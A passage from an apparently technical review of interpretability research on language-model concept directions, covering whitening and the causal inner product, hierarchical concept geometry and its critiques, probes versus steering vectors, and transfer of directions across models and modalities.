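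Park and colleagues estimated a direction for each of their 27 concepts from 4 to 63 word pairs. In LLaMA-2, the directions for separable concepts were in most cases nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and the researchers were surprised to find the same under the ordinary dot product. The causal inner product still did better in some cases. The direction from frequent to infrequent words had large ordinary dot products with many unrelated concepts, but smaller causal inner products with them. The English-to-French direction had a small ordinary dot product with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, but a large causal inner product with both.

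In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product didn't reflect the concepts' meanings, while the causal one still did. Park and colleagues suggest that the origin matters in Gemma because it uses the same embedding table for input and output. But every direction compared is an average of differences between words, so the origin cancels out. Unequal variance is a more likely cause. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, found that the singular values of LLaMA-2's centered token matrix lie in a narrow range. Its variances are therefore fairly even, so whitening changes its geometry less.

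Related concepts also formed visible blocks under the causal inner product, but some of this pattern may come from shared words. For example, the directions from "adding" to "adds" and from "adding" to "added" share the word "adding". If all the whitened token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, these two directions would have a cosine of 0.5 whatever the words meant. Repeating the comparison using each word in only one concept would remove this effect.

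### From pairs to hierarchies

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, "cat" has no non-animal counterpart in the way that "king" has the female counterpart "queen". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to such concepts. Adding a vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favoring mammals over birds, or cats over dogs. This requires every animal word to have exactly the same dot product with the vector. They use this shared value to set the vector's length. They expect real models to satisfy the condition only approximately.

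Under the causal inner product, the following vectors are then perpendicular:

- animal and (mammal − animal)
- animal and (bird − mammal)
- (animal − plant) and (bird − mammal)
- (animal − organism) and (mammal − animal)

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a vector perpendicular to it. For example, if animal were (2, 0, 0), mammal could be (2, 1, 0) and bird could be (2, 0, 1). Mammal and bird would then have a cosine of 0.8 because they share the animal component.

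A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} corresponds to a polytope, a shape whose corners are the members' vectors. Park and colleagues prove that if the model can give the members any combination of probabilities, the shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

They tested the theory on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. Each category had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They whitened the unembedding vectors and estimated each category's vector with linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which the category's words have high and similar scores. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0, as predicted, but not when they centered the unembedding vectors without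 whitening them.

### The same patterns in nonsense categories

Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that whitening and high dimension are enough to produce these patterns. They reran the original analysis code on word lists that should have given different results.

Golechha and colleagues first tested a set of emotions. Joy and sadness are opposites, so joy words should have negative scores along the sadness direction. Instead, their scores clustered around 0, much as in the animal plots. The second set, five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, produced similar right angles and simplices. The researchers then replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with random numbers, and the animal categories still formed the same patterns.

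The simplices are the easiest to explain. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and similarly, a handful of points in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form a simplex. Golechha and colleagues also object to making opposites perpendicular on practical grounds, because moving an activation away from sadness then no longer moves it toward joy.

### Proof for a small vocabulary

The equal cosines that whitening produces in a small sample also make differences between words exactly perpendicular, regardless of meaning. Put n centered word vectors in the rows of a matrix X and suppose that they span n − 1 dimensions, the most that n centered points can span. This requires n to be no larger than d + 1. The singular value decomposition writes X as

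X = √n USVᵀ

where the n − 1 columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, S is diagonal, and the columns of V are the principal components. The covariance matrix is XᵀX/n = VS²Vᵀ, so whitening within the span gives

Z = XVS⁻¹ = √n U

Because X is centered, each of its columns sums to 0, and so does each column of U. There are n − 1 of them, so they span every list of n numbers that sums to 0. It follows that UUᵀ = I − J/n, where J is a matrix of ones. The dot products between whitened words are therefore

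ZZᵀ = nI − J

Every word has a dot product of n − 1 with itself and −1 with every other word. For four different words a, b, c and e,

(z_a − z_b)·(z_c − z_e) = −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0

The same cancellation occurs for differences between the averages of disjoint lists, and it also produces the hierarchical pattern. If we treat "carrot", "Tuesday" and "violin" as a family, their average is exactly perpendicular to the difference between "carrot" and "Tuesday".

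The proof also implies that "queen" minus "king" is perpendicular to "woman" minus "man" after whitening. This doesn't rule out shared offsets, because the proof applies only when the centered vectors span n − 1 dimensions. If the two differences had been equal before whitening, the four words would have formed a parallelogram, and the centered vectors would have spanned fewer dimensions.

### More words than dimensions

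Real vocabularies are much larger than the proof allows. *Representational Capacity* (2026) gives typical sizes of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, with 768 to 8,192 dimensions. That many vectors can't all be perpendicular in so few dimensions, but whitening still determines the typical size of the cosines between them.

With N tokens in d dimensions, ZZᵀ equals N times a matrix P that projects onto d dimensions. A projection satisfies P² = P, so the squared entries in each row sum to that row's diagonal entry. If the whitened vectors have equal lengths, every diagonal entry is d/N. Two results follow:

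- The root-mean-square cosine between different tokens is about √(1/d − 1/N).
- Each token's squared cosines with all N tokens, including itself, sum to N/d.

| Model | Tokens | Dimensions | Typical cosine | Sum of squared cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 0.015 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 256,000 | 2,048 | 0.022 | 125 |

A random matrix of the same size would also give a typical cosine of 0.02 after whitening, so that value is not evidence about what the model learned. Random vectors also start out nearly perpendicular before whitening, and *Representational Capacity* argues that training largely preserves this.

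But whitening doesn't determine which tokens have the larger cosines. In Gemma, where each word's squared cosines add up to 125, a hundred animal words could all have cosines of 0.5 with one another and account for only about 25 of that total. In LLaMA-2, the cosine shared by the same group couldn't exceed about 0.26. So clusters of related words can survive whitening, especially when the vocabulary is much larger than the dimension. The informative results are the cases where directions aren't nearly perpendicular.

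### The reply and the shuffled controls

Kiho Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness didn't include a vector for joy, because its axes came from sadness and from emotions as a whole. Estimating both vectors from the same word lists gave a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy. Sadness therefore isn't perpendicular to that difference, but this isn't a sign of meaningful structure, because the cosine between either of two perpendicular vectors of equal length and that vector minus the other is always 0.71. The 0.22 is more informative because it fits the idea that joy and sadness share an emotion component.

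Park and colleagues also argued that joy and sadness needn't point in opposite directions, because some contexts make both words more likely. This argument is consistent with their definition but doesn't resolve the concern about steering from one to the other.

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the team added several to the paper. One assigns each category a random parent. Another shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words, which leaves the set of vectors and its whitening unchanged but removes the link to meaning. The team ran both controls on complete word lists and again on a random 70% of each list, chosen separately for parent and child. The table shows the cosine between the parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors.

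| Vectors | Complete lists | Separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | near 0 | near 0 |
| Original with a random parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |
| Shuffled | near 0 | around −0.2 |

Random parents are a poor control for testing whether high dimension alone explains the right angles, although Park and colleagues take the random-parent result as evidence that it doesn't. If a child c and a random parent r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between r and c − r is −0.71, because r appears in both vectors with opposite signs. The test would therefore not produce right angles even for unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space.

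The shuffled vectors give right angles on complete lists because every child word is also a parent word. If a parent has m words with perpendicular vectors of squared length d, their average has squared length d/m. The average of any subset of these vectors also has a dot product of d/m with the parent's average. The difference between the child's average and the parent's average therefore has a dot product of exactly 0 with the parent's average. Park and colleagues give this derivation themselves.

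Separate samples break the match because the parent's average then depends partly on words missing from the child's sample. For perpendicular vectors of equal length, the same calculation predicts a cosine of −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter. The observed −0.2 is about what sampling alone would produce. With the original vectors, the cosine stays near 0, which suggests that words in a real category share a component that doesn't depend on which words are sampled.

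That is good evidence for shared components, but weaker evidence for a special right angle between levels of the hierarchy. If category vectors are plain averages and each of the parent's words belongs to exactly one child, the differences between children and parent cancel when weighted by category size. The weighted average of their dot products with the parent is therefore 0 in any space, whitened or not, so the evidence has to come from how closely the individual dot products cluster around 0. Park and colleagues don't use plain averages, but they describe their vectors as similar to them.

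### Predictions that whitening doesn't guarantee

Several other results depend on the link between vectors and meanings. Whitening is a linear map, so it can't make unrelated offsets parallel. In the first paper, Park and colleagues found shared offsets for 26 of the 27 concepts. They left out each word pair in turn, estimated the concept's direction from the remaining pairs, and checked that the omitted pairs aligned with it much better than 100,000 random pairs did.

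In a similar test in the WordNet experiments, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and scored the rest on a scale where 1 means full membership. The held-out words averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out words averaged about 0. Shuffling also removed the similarity between siblings such as mammals and birds, but parents and children stayed similar because they still shared words.

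Simplices can be tested in the same way. One reader of the objection drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and found that they also formed simplices, but with corners closer to the center than those of the animal categories. Averaging more random vectors moves the result toward the center, while a component that the vectors really share remains. The distance of unseen words from the center would therefore be more informative than the shape.

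Selective control is harder to judge. Park and colleagues scaled the difference between two parent categories to unit length, added it to the final activation, and calculated how much the log-odds between pairs of words changed. The table gives averages and standard deviations over word pairs.

| Vector added | Change for parent pairs | Child pairs | Change for child pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal to reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
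| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal to food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete to player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The calculation uses only the added vector and the unembedding vectors, so it restates the geometry in terms of probabilities and gives the same result for every text. Whitening would lead us to expect the small average changes for child pairs. Individual pairs do change, and a shift of 1.2 multiplies the odds between two words by more than three. In a whitened space, the difference between two random tokens has a standard deviation of about 1.4 along any direction, so the child pairs vary about as much as random pairs would.

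The large changes for parent pairs are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because they were measured on the same words used to estimate the vectors. In 2,048 dimensions, the difference between the averages of two random groups of 50 words would shift those same words by about 9, and the shift would be smaller for larger groups. Measuring the effect on words left out of the estimate would show how much of the control generalizes.

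### Should related concepts be perpendicular?

Even if whitening isolates concepts successfully, it may remove associations that researchers want to study. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) compared Gemma-3 with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. It estimated a direction for each of 28 scales, using ten pairs of antonyms per scale. The cosines of 301 words with these directions correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Whitening reduced the average correlation by about 20%.

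People who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind, and the raw directions reflect such patterns. Across pairs of scales, the cosine between the two directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between human ratings on those scales. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the input embedding of "winter" toward "beautiful", the model also rated winter as kinder. Such side effects were larger for scales with more similar directions, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

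Whitening amplifies noise, which could account for some of the lost correlation. The result also shows a conflict between separating concepts causally and measuring how people associate them. Something can be soft and cruel, so softness and kindness seem causally separable, and a causal inner product should make their directions perpendicular. But people associate softness with kindness, and a measure of association should preserve that. If soft words in the vocabulary also tend to be kind ones, the assumption of uncorrelated scores fails for these concepts, and the inverse covariance may not be a causal inner product for them.

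Hierarchies may also arise without perpendicular concepts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives them from how often words appear near each other. In balanced branches of WordNet, the first principal components separate broad groups and later ones separate finer groups, both in word2vec and in large language models. The order from broad to fine depends on unequal variances, so whitening fitted to the same words would erase it.

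Being able to read concepts linearly also doesn't imply that their vectors are at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that two features can have almost parallel vectors and still be readable separately. For instance, a model could represent two features by (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. The probe (0.5, 5) gives the first a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. This works because the probe is about five times as long as the feature vectors. Different features have to be nearly perpendicular if the vectors and probes all have lengths close to 1, but lengths, like angles, depend on the choice of coordinates.

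### Beyond the final layer

The argument for the causal inner product relies on the softmax, so it applies only to the final activations and the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues call the geometry of earlier layers an open question. Their method also works only for concepts that fit in single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, and studies hierarchies in intermediate layers instead.

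Nguyen and Leng applied the whitening idea to activations at many layers. They took the differences in activations between contrasting prompts, such as true and false answers, divided each difference by its length and added up the results. They did this once with ordinary length and once with length under the causal inner product. The two versions gave very similar directions for truthfulness and utility in LLaMA-2, which Nguyen and Leng attribute to the model's even variances. The formula also limits how much the choice of length could matter, because it changes only the weights on the same difference vectors. If all the differences were equally long under each measure, the directions would be identical even in a very uneven space. The comparison doesn't test whether whitening changes the angle between two concepts.

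Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the hierarchy into a sparse autoencoder. Each general feature, such as "dog", has its own small autoencoder for more specific features, such as "corgi", which can be active only when the general feature is. They trained it on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, and it reconstructed them better than a standard autoencoder. This is some evidence that hierarchies are useful, but the design also adds many specific features, so the improvement doesn't show that the levels are perpendicular.

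Muchane and colleagues use a training penalty that doesn't require choosing an inner product. It pushes the vector that detects one feature to be perpendicular to the vector that writes a different one. Like the product of a probe and a steering vector, the dot product of these two vectors stays the same when the space is stretched. A value of 0 means that, in any coordinates, writing one feature doesn't trigger the autoencoder's detector for the other. Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether the penalty makes features easier to combine, because they have no good way to measure that, but it did reduce the number of features that were never used.

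## Is the direction that best detects a concept also the best one for changing it?

The direction that best detects a concept is usually not the best one for changing it. A detection direction has to cancel whatever else varies in the embeddings, while changing the concept requires moving an embedding the way the concept does. When variance is unequal across the embedding space, the two can point in very different directions, and a correction that improves a detector can weaken a steering vector.

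### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier with linear classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that a sensor can get a large weight without picking up the activity under study, although many neuroscientists take a large weight as a sign that it does. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and another records only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, so the second sensor gets as much weight as the first even though it records none of the signal.

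Haufe and colleagues call the weights (1, −1) a filter. The corresponding pattern is (1, 0), which describes how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. Multiplying a filter w by the covariance matrix Σ of the data gives its pattern, up to scale:

a ∝ Σw

If the signal has variance 1 and the heartbeat has variance 4, Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and Σ(1, −1) = (1, 0).

A single electrical source in the brain spreads across scalp sensors in a predictable way, so researchers can check patterns and filters against the physics. For five components of one recording, the best-fitting single source matched the patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but the filters with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56. There is no such check for language models, so researchers have to test directions by intervening.

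A pattern also contains anything that correlates with the signal. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, the pattern for truth includes length.

### The Fisher discriminant

Suppose two classes have means that differ by Δμ and share a within-class covariance matrix Σ_W. A probe w gives scores whose class averages differ by w·Δμ and whose variance within each class is wᵀΣ_W w. The Fisher discriminant is the probe that maximizes

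(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w)

Substituting v = Σ_W^(1/2) w turns this into (v·Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ)² / ‖v‖², which is largest when v points along Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ. Solving for w gives

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ

For example, suppose the mean difference is (1, 1) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with within-class variances of 9 and 1. The discriminant is (1/9, 1), and its cosine with the mean difference is 0.78. If both classes are normally distributed, a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it 77% of the time using the discriminant and 67% of the time using the mean difference. These percentages correspond to AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.67, where chance is 0.5.

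A low cosine between directions from two methods need not mean that the methods found two concepts. Here, both vectors come from the same data and describe the same concept, yet their cosine is 0.78, and in thousands of dimensions it can be much lower. Multiplying the discriminant by the covariance of all the data converts it to a pattern and removes the discrepancy. With classes of equal size, this covariance is Σ_W + ¼ΔμΔμᵀ, and multiplying (1/9, 1) by it gives (1.28, 1.28), which points along the mean difference.

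Whitening with Σ_W makes the mean difference and the discriminant identical, but it doesn't determine which one to use in the original space. Mapping the shared direction back as a displacement gives the mean difference, and mapping it back as a probe gives the discriminant. Adding the whitened vector directly to an unwhitened activation would be a mistake.

For comparing two probes, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data:

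cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

The covariance-weighted cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.01, the probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.71 but a weighted cosine of 0.995, because they differ only in a coordinate that hardly varies. For truth probes trained in different domains, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe transferred (measured by AUROC), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

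Much of that fit follows from algebra. If the test domain's own probe is close to its Fisher discriminant, multiplying it by Σ gives approximately that domain's mean difference. The weighted cosine is then roughly proportional to the gap between the other probe's mean scores for the two classes, divided by the spread of its scores, which is nearly what AUROC measures. The weighted cosine is still the better choice for checking whether two probes detect the same thing.

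### Interventions on truth and on image shortcuts

Marks and Tegmark build a probe from the difference between class means and call it a mass-mean probe. They correct for covariance only on data like the training data, and use the difference alone for other datasets and for interventions.

In their interventions, they added a truth direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary and subtracted it for true ones. An effect of 0 means that the model's answer didn't change, and 1 means that it treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse. The directions in this table come from statements about cities and their negations:

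| Model and change | Logistic regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, true to false | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons across four training sets of true and false statements, although both methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. *MURANO* (2026), which introduces software for such experiments, replicated the original effects of 0.85 and 0.97, obtaining 0.88 and 0.98.

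The choice of scale favored the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true statement. For the mass-mean probe, that vector is the whole mean difference. For any other probe, it is the projection of the mean difference onto the probe's direction, so if the cosine between the two is 0.3, the vector is only 30% as long. Some of logistic regression's weaker effect may therefore come from its shorter vector.

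A large effect also doesn't prove that a direction represents the intended concept. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a mean difference between likely and unlikely text classified truth poorly on several datasets but had effects of 0.70 and 0.54.

Image models allow a more direct test, because researchers can add a concept to a picture and record how the activations change. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) pasted timestamps onto photographs of skin lesions, brightened hand X-rays and altered body parts of synthetic birds. They compared concept activation vectors, which are usually the weights of a linear classifier, with patterns. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the difference between the mean activations of images with and without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network and on all three datasets, the pattern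 was closer to the true change, while the classifier weights separated the images better. Rescaling the activations beforehand brought the weights closer to the true change, but the pattern was still closer.

That result follows partly from the method, because a mean difference directly estimates the average change when the concept is unrelated to everything else in the images. Using the vectors to correct a model is a harder test. Pahde and colleagues trained networks that relied on the timestamp to recognize melanoma, then fine-tuned them with a penalty on sensitivity to the estimated timestamp direction. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the evidence behind a prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern, but no lower than 0.54 with any of four classifiers. In ResNet-18, the pattern raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 0.54 to 0.73, while the best classifier raised it to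 0.60. However, the pattern also lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76. They still recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present in an image.

### Steering at equal side effects

A longer steering vector usually changes the target concept more, but it also changes everything else more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at equal side effect, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their directions run from a version of the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference:

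w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A larger constant λ reduces the covariance's effect on w_λ. λ is measured in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-coordinate example, τ is 5, and the cosine between w_λ and the mean difference rises from 0.78 at λ = 0 to 0.93 at λ = τ and 0.997 at λ = 10τ. Real activations have more dimensions than there are labeled examples, so Σ_W has no inverse and some regularization is necessary.

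The study measured detection by AUROC on held-out examples. For steering, it added each direction at six strengths and recorded how much this changed the next-word probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. It then compared the directions' steering effects at strengths that changed these probabilities equally. For truthfulness, the effect was the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one on TruthfulQA. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive over negative words after the start of a Yelp review followed by the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

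Detection was best near λ = τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest between λ = 10τ and λ = 316τ, much closer to the mean difference.

They repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the range of best steering directions lay further toward the mean difference than the range of best probes. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer the model. In 55 of the 59, the two ranges didn't overlap at all. Layers of the same model resemble each other, so the results amount to far fewer than 60 independent confirmations, but the pattern is very consistent.

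A simple approximation explains most of the difference in how well directions change the model's behavior. It assumes that the behavior responds only to the part of the added vector that lies along the mean difference. Directions near the best probe have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. The limit on side effects allows them to be added only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as the mean difference, which doesn't make up for the low cosine. Across the whole range of directions, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or higher for every model and concept.

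### Can an intermediate direction beat the mean difference?

It is much less clear whether any direction steers better than the mean difference. In the main experiments, the directions came from texts that were longer than the steered prompts or worded differently, so Sadeghi and Becker ran a second version with matching texts. They chose the best direction using half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect.

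| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = τ, matched texts | Best direction | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

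For sentiment, an intermediate direction initially beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The 1.87 for Gemma mostly reflects a weaker mean difference, whose effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 with matched texts. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction also clearly beat the mean difference at some other layers, and in two models when steering used rotation instead of addition.

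Dominant dimensions could explain why an intermediate direction sometimes helps. The formula divides the part of the mean difference along each principal component by that component's variance plus λ. At λ = 100τ, it substantially shrinks only components with roughly a hundred times the average variance or more and keeps the relative sizes of the rest almost unchanged, so it partly removes the top components. Gemma's mean difference has an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet it steers both, so much of its length probably lies along directions unrelated to either concept. Removing the top few components from the mean difference and steering with what remains would test this explanation.

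The difference between detection and steering is less clear for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker estimated its direction from questions that the models could or couldn't answer. When a model's wrong answers varied across attempts, steering with the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it was clearly weaker only in Llama. When the model repeated the same wrong answer, the mean difference raised the share by at most 5 points.

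All of these results concern changes in probabilities or short answers. The truthfulness directions also came from the same dataset as the test questions, so they may work less well on other kinds of falsehood.

### Transfer between models

Probes and steering vectors transform differently under a change of coordinates, so moving them from one model to another also requires different rules. If a linear map fitted on neutral text predicts model B's activations from model A's as h_B ≈ Mh_A + c, then a steering vector δ from model A becomes Mδ in model B. A probe w from model A needs a separately fitted reverse map, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c′, and becomes Nᵀw.

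Probes and steering vectors need different rules for transfer between models. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes into Gemma using the rule for steering vectors, the probes reached at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. With the correct rule, they reached 86% to 91%.

Each concept gave six transfers, one for every ordered pair of models. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC, while the transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect. The share kept was lower for steering than for detection in 11 of the 12 transfers. This is only weak evidence that models agree more on how to detect a concept than on how to change it. AUROC can't exceed 1, which makes the losses of good probes look smaller. On a scale without that ceiling, the steering share was lower in 9 of the 12 transfers. The maps also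 fitted the concept texts much worse than neutral text, which could have hurt steering more than detection.

The sentiment directions transferred into Gemma also show that cosine similarity can be a poor guide to steering effect. The vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference. From these cosines alone, they would seem unrelated to sentiment in Gemma, but they had 72% and 70% of the mean difference's steering effect.

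### Steering with examples of only one kind

Computing a mean difference requires examples without the concept, and some concepts have no obvious opposite. Averaging only the positive examples avoids this requirement, but the result includes the mean offset that the subtraction would have removed. If the offset has length 3 and the concept adds a perpendicular component of length 1, the average has a cosine similarity of only about 0.32 with the concept direction.

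In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. They then centered each genre's average by subtracting the average activation over a sample of general training text. Before centering, the five tokens promoted most were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centering, the top tokens for fantasy included "enchanted" and "magical", and those for science fiction included "interstellar".

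Centering also improved steering. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-J's activations over examples of simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to the model's activations on prompts without examples. At layer 15, centering raised average accuracy on six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation, and centering didn't help at every layer. The researchers expected centering to help more where activations were more anisotropic, but differences in anisotropy between layers didn't predict how much it helped.

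The reference text also determines what remains in the vector. Subtracting the average of general text from the average of fantasy stories leaves what is typical of stories in general as well as what is typical of fantasy. Subtracting the average of other stories instead should isolate the genre better.

### Measuring distance by the model's outputs

Instead of correcting for how activations vary, a researcher can correct for how strongly the model's predictions react to them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measure the cost of adding a vector δ at some layer by how much it changes the predicted probabilities of the next token. For small changes, this cost is approximately

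½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

J describes how the final activation responds to small changes at the chosen layer. H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. The causal inner product also uses a covariance matrix of unembedding vectors, but it weights every token equally and applies only at the final layer.

The gradient q of the concept score is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Of all the changes δ that raise the score by a fixed amount, the one with the smallest ½δᵀGδ is proportional to G⁻¹q. If q is (1, 1) and G is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, raising the score by 1 along q takes the vector (0.5, 0.5), for which ½δᵀGδ is 1.25. The vector (0.1, 0.9) raises the score by the same amount and has the smallest possible value, 0.45.

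The formula resembles the Fisher discriminant, but G⁻¹ turns a probe into a displacement, whereas Σ_W⁻¹ turns a displacement into a probe. G also measures how much a change in the activations affects the predictions, not how much the activations vary, so their covariance can't substitute for it. In the last layer of GPT-2, for example, the dominant dimensions vary a great deal but hardly affect the predictions.

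Wang and colleagues tested the method on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". They compared methods at points where each gave the new form the same probability, and measured how much each changed the relative probabilities of all other tokens. The table gives the median change relative to *FishBack*, at four layers of GPT-2 Small and at an early and a middle layer of the larger models.

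| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the mean difference | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Same procedure with G replaced by the identity matrix | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The second row isolates the benefit of G because both versions recompute the direction for each text as they go. That benefit was no longer statistically significant about three quarters of the way through the larger models. The mean difference caused less disturbance than *FishBack* in roughly 30% of cases. It also needs far less computation, since *FishBack* requires a few hundred partial runs of an 8-billion-parameter model for each text.

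Wang and colleagues argue that three concepts are enough because, in their approximation, steering with G never causes more side effects than steering without it. Their argument covers small changes to the next token, but not whether the method gives useful control over longer text. Unlike truthfulness, verb forms also have short lists of matching words, which make it easy to separate the intended change from side effects.

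### Choosing a direction for a purpose

| Purpose | Best-supported choice | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept in familiar kinds of data | Regularized Fisher discriminant | Whether its covariance correction helps on unfamiliar data |
| Changing a concept, given contrasting examples | Mean difference | When shrinking its dominant directions helps |
| Changing a concept, given only positive examples | Average minus a reference average | Which reference text works best |
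| Changing a word choice with few side effects | Direction based on output sensitivity | Concepts that span whole sentences |
| Checking whether two probes agree | Covariance-weighted cosine | Concepts other than truth |

For most steering, the plain mean difference is a sensible default because it needs no covariance estimate or tuning. *FishBack* and the intermediate directions of Sadeghi and Becker both try to improve on it, but neither paper compares the two methods. One paper defines side effects as changes on unrelated sentences, while the other defines them as changes to other words in the steered text. A method could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a fair comparison would need both.

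## Can concepts be compared across images and text despite the gap?

A concept direction found in one modality can work in the other despite the gap between image and text embeddings. If the gap is a constant offset, it cancels when we subtract one embedding from another of the same modality. How well directions transfer in practice depends on how else the image and text embeddings differ.

### Why a constant gap cancels

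Suppose a model gave two photographs and two captions the following embeddings (the numbers are invented). The first coordinate encodes modality, and the second distinguishes dogs from cats.

| | Dog | Cat | Dog minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (0, 2) |
| Caption | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (0, 2) |

The dog photograph has a cosine of 0.6 with the cat photograph but −0.6 with its own caption. The direction from cat to dog is still the same in both modalities, so adding the direction computed from the captions to the cat photograph's embedding gives exactly the dog photograph's embedding. The dog photograph's own caption still ranks above the cat caption, which has a cosine of −1 with the photograph. Subtracting each modality's mean from its embeddings raises the cosine between each photograph and its caption to 1.

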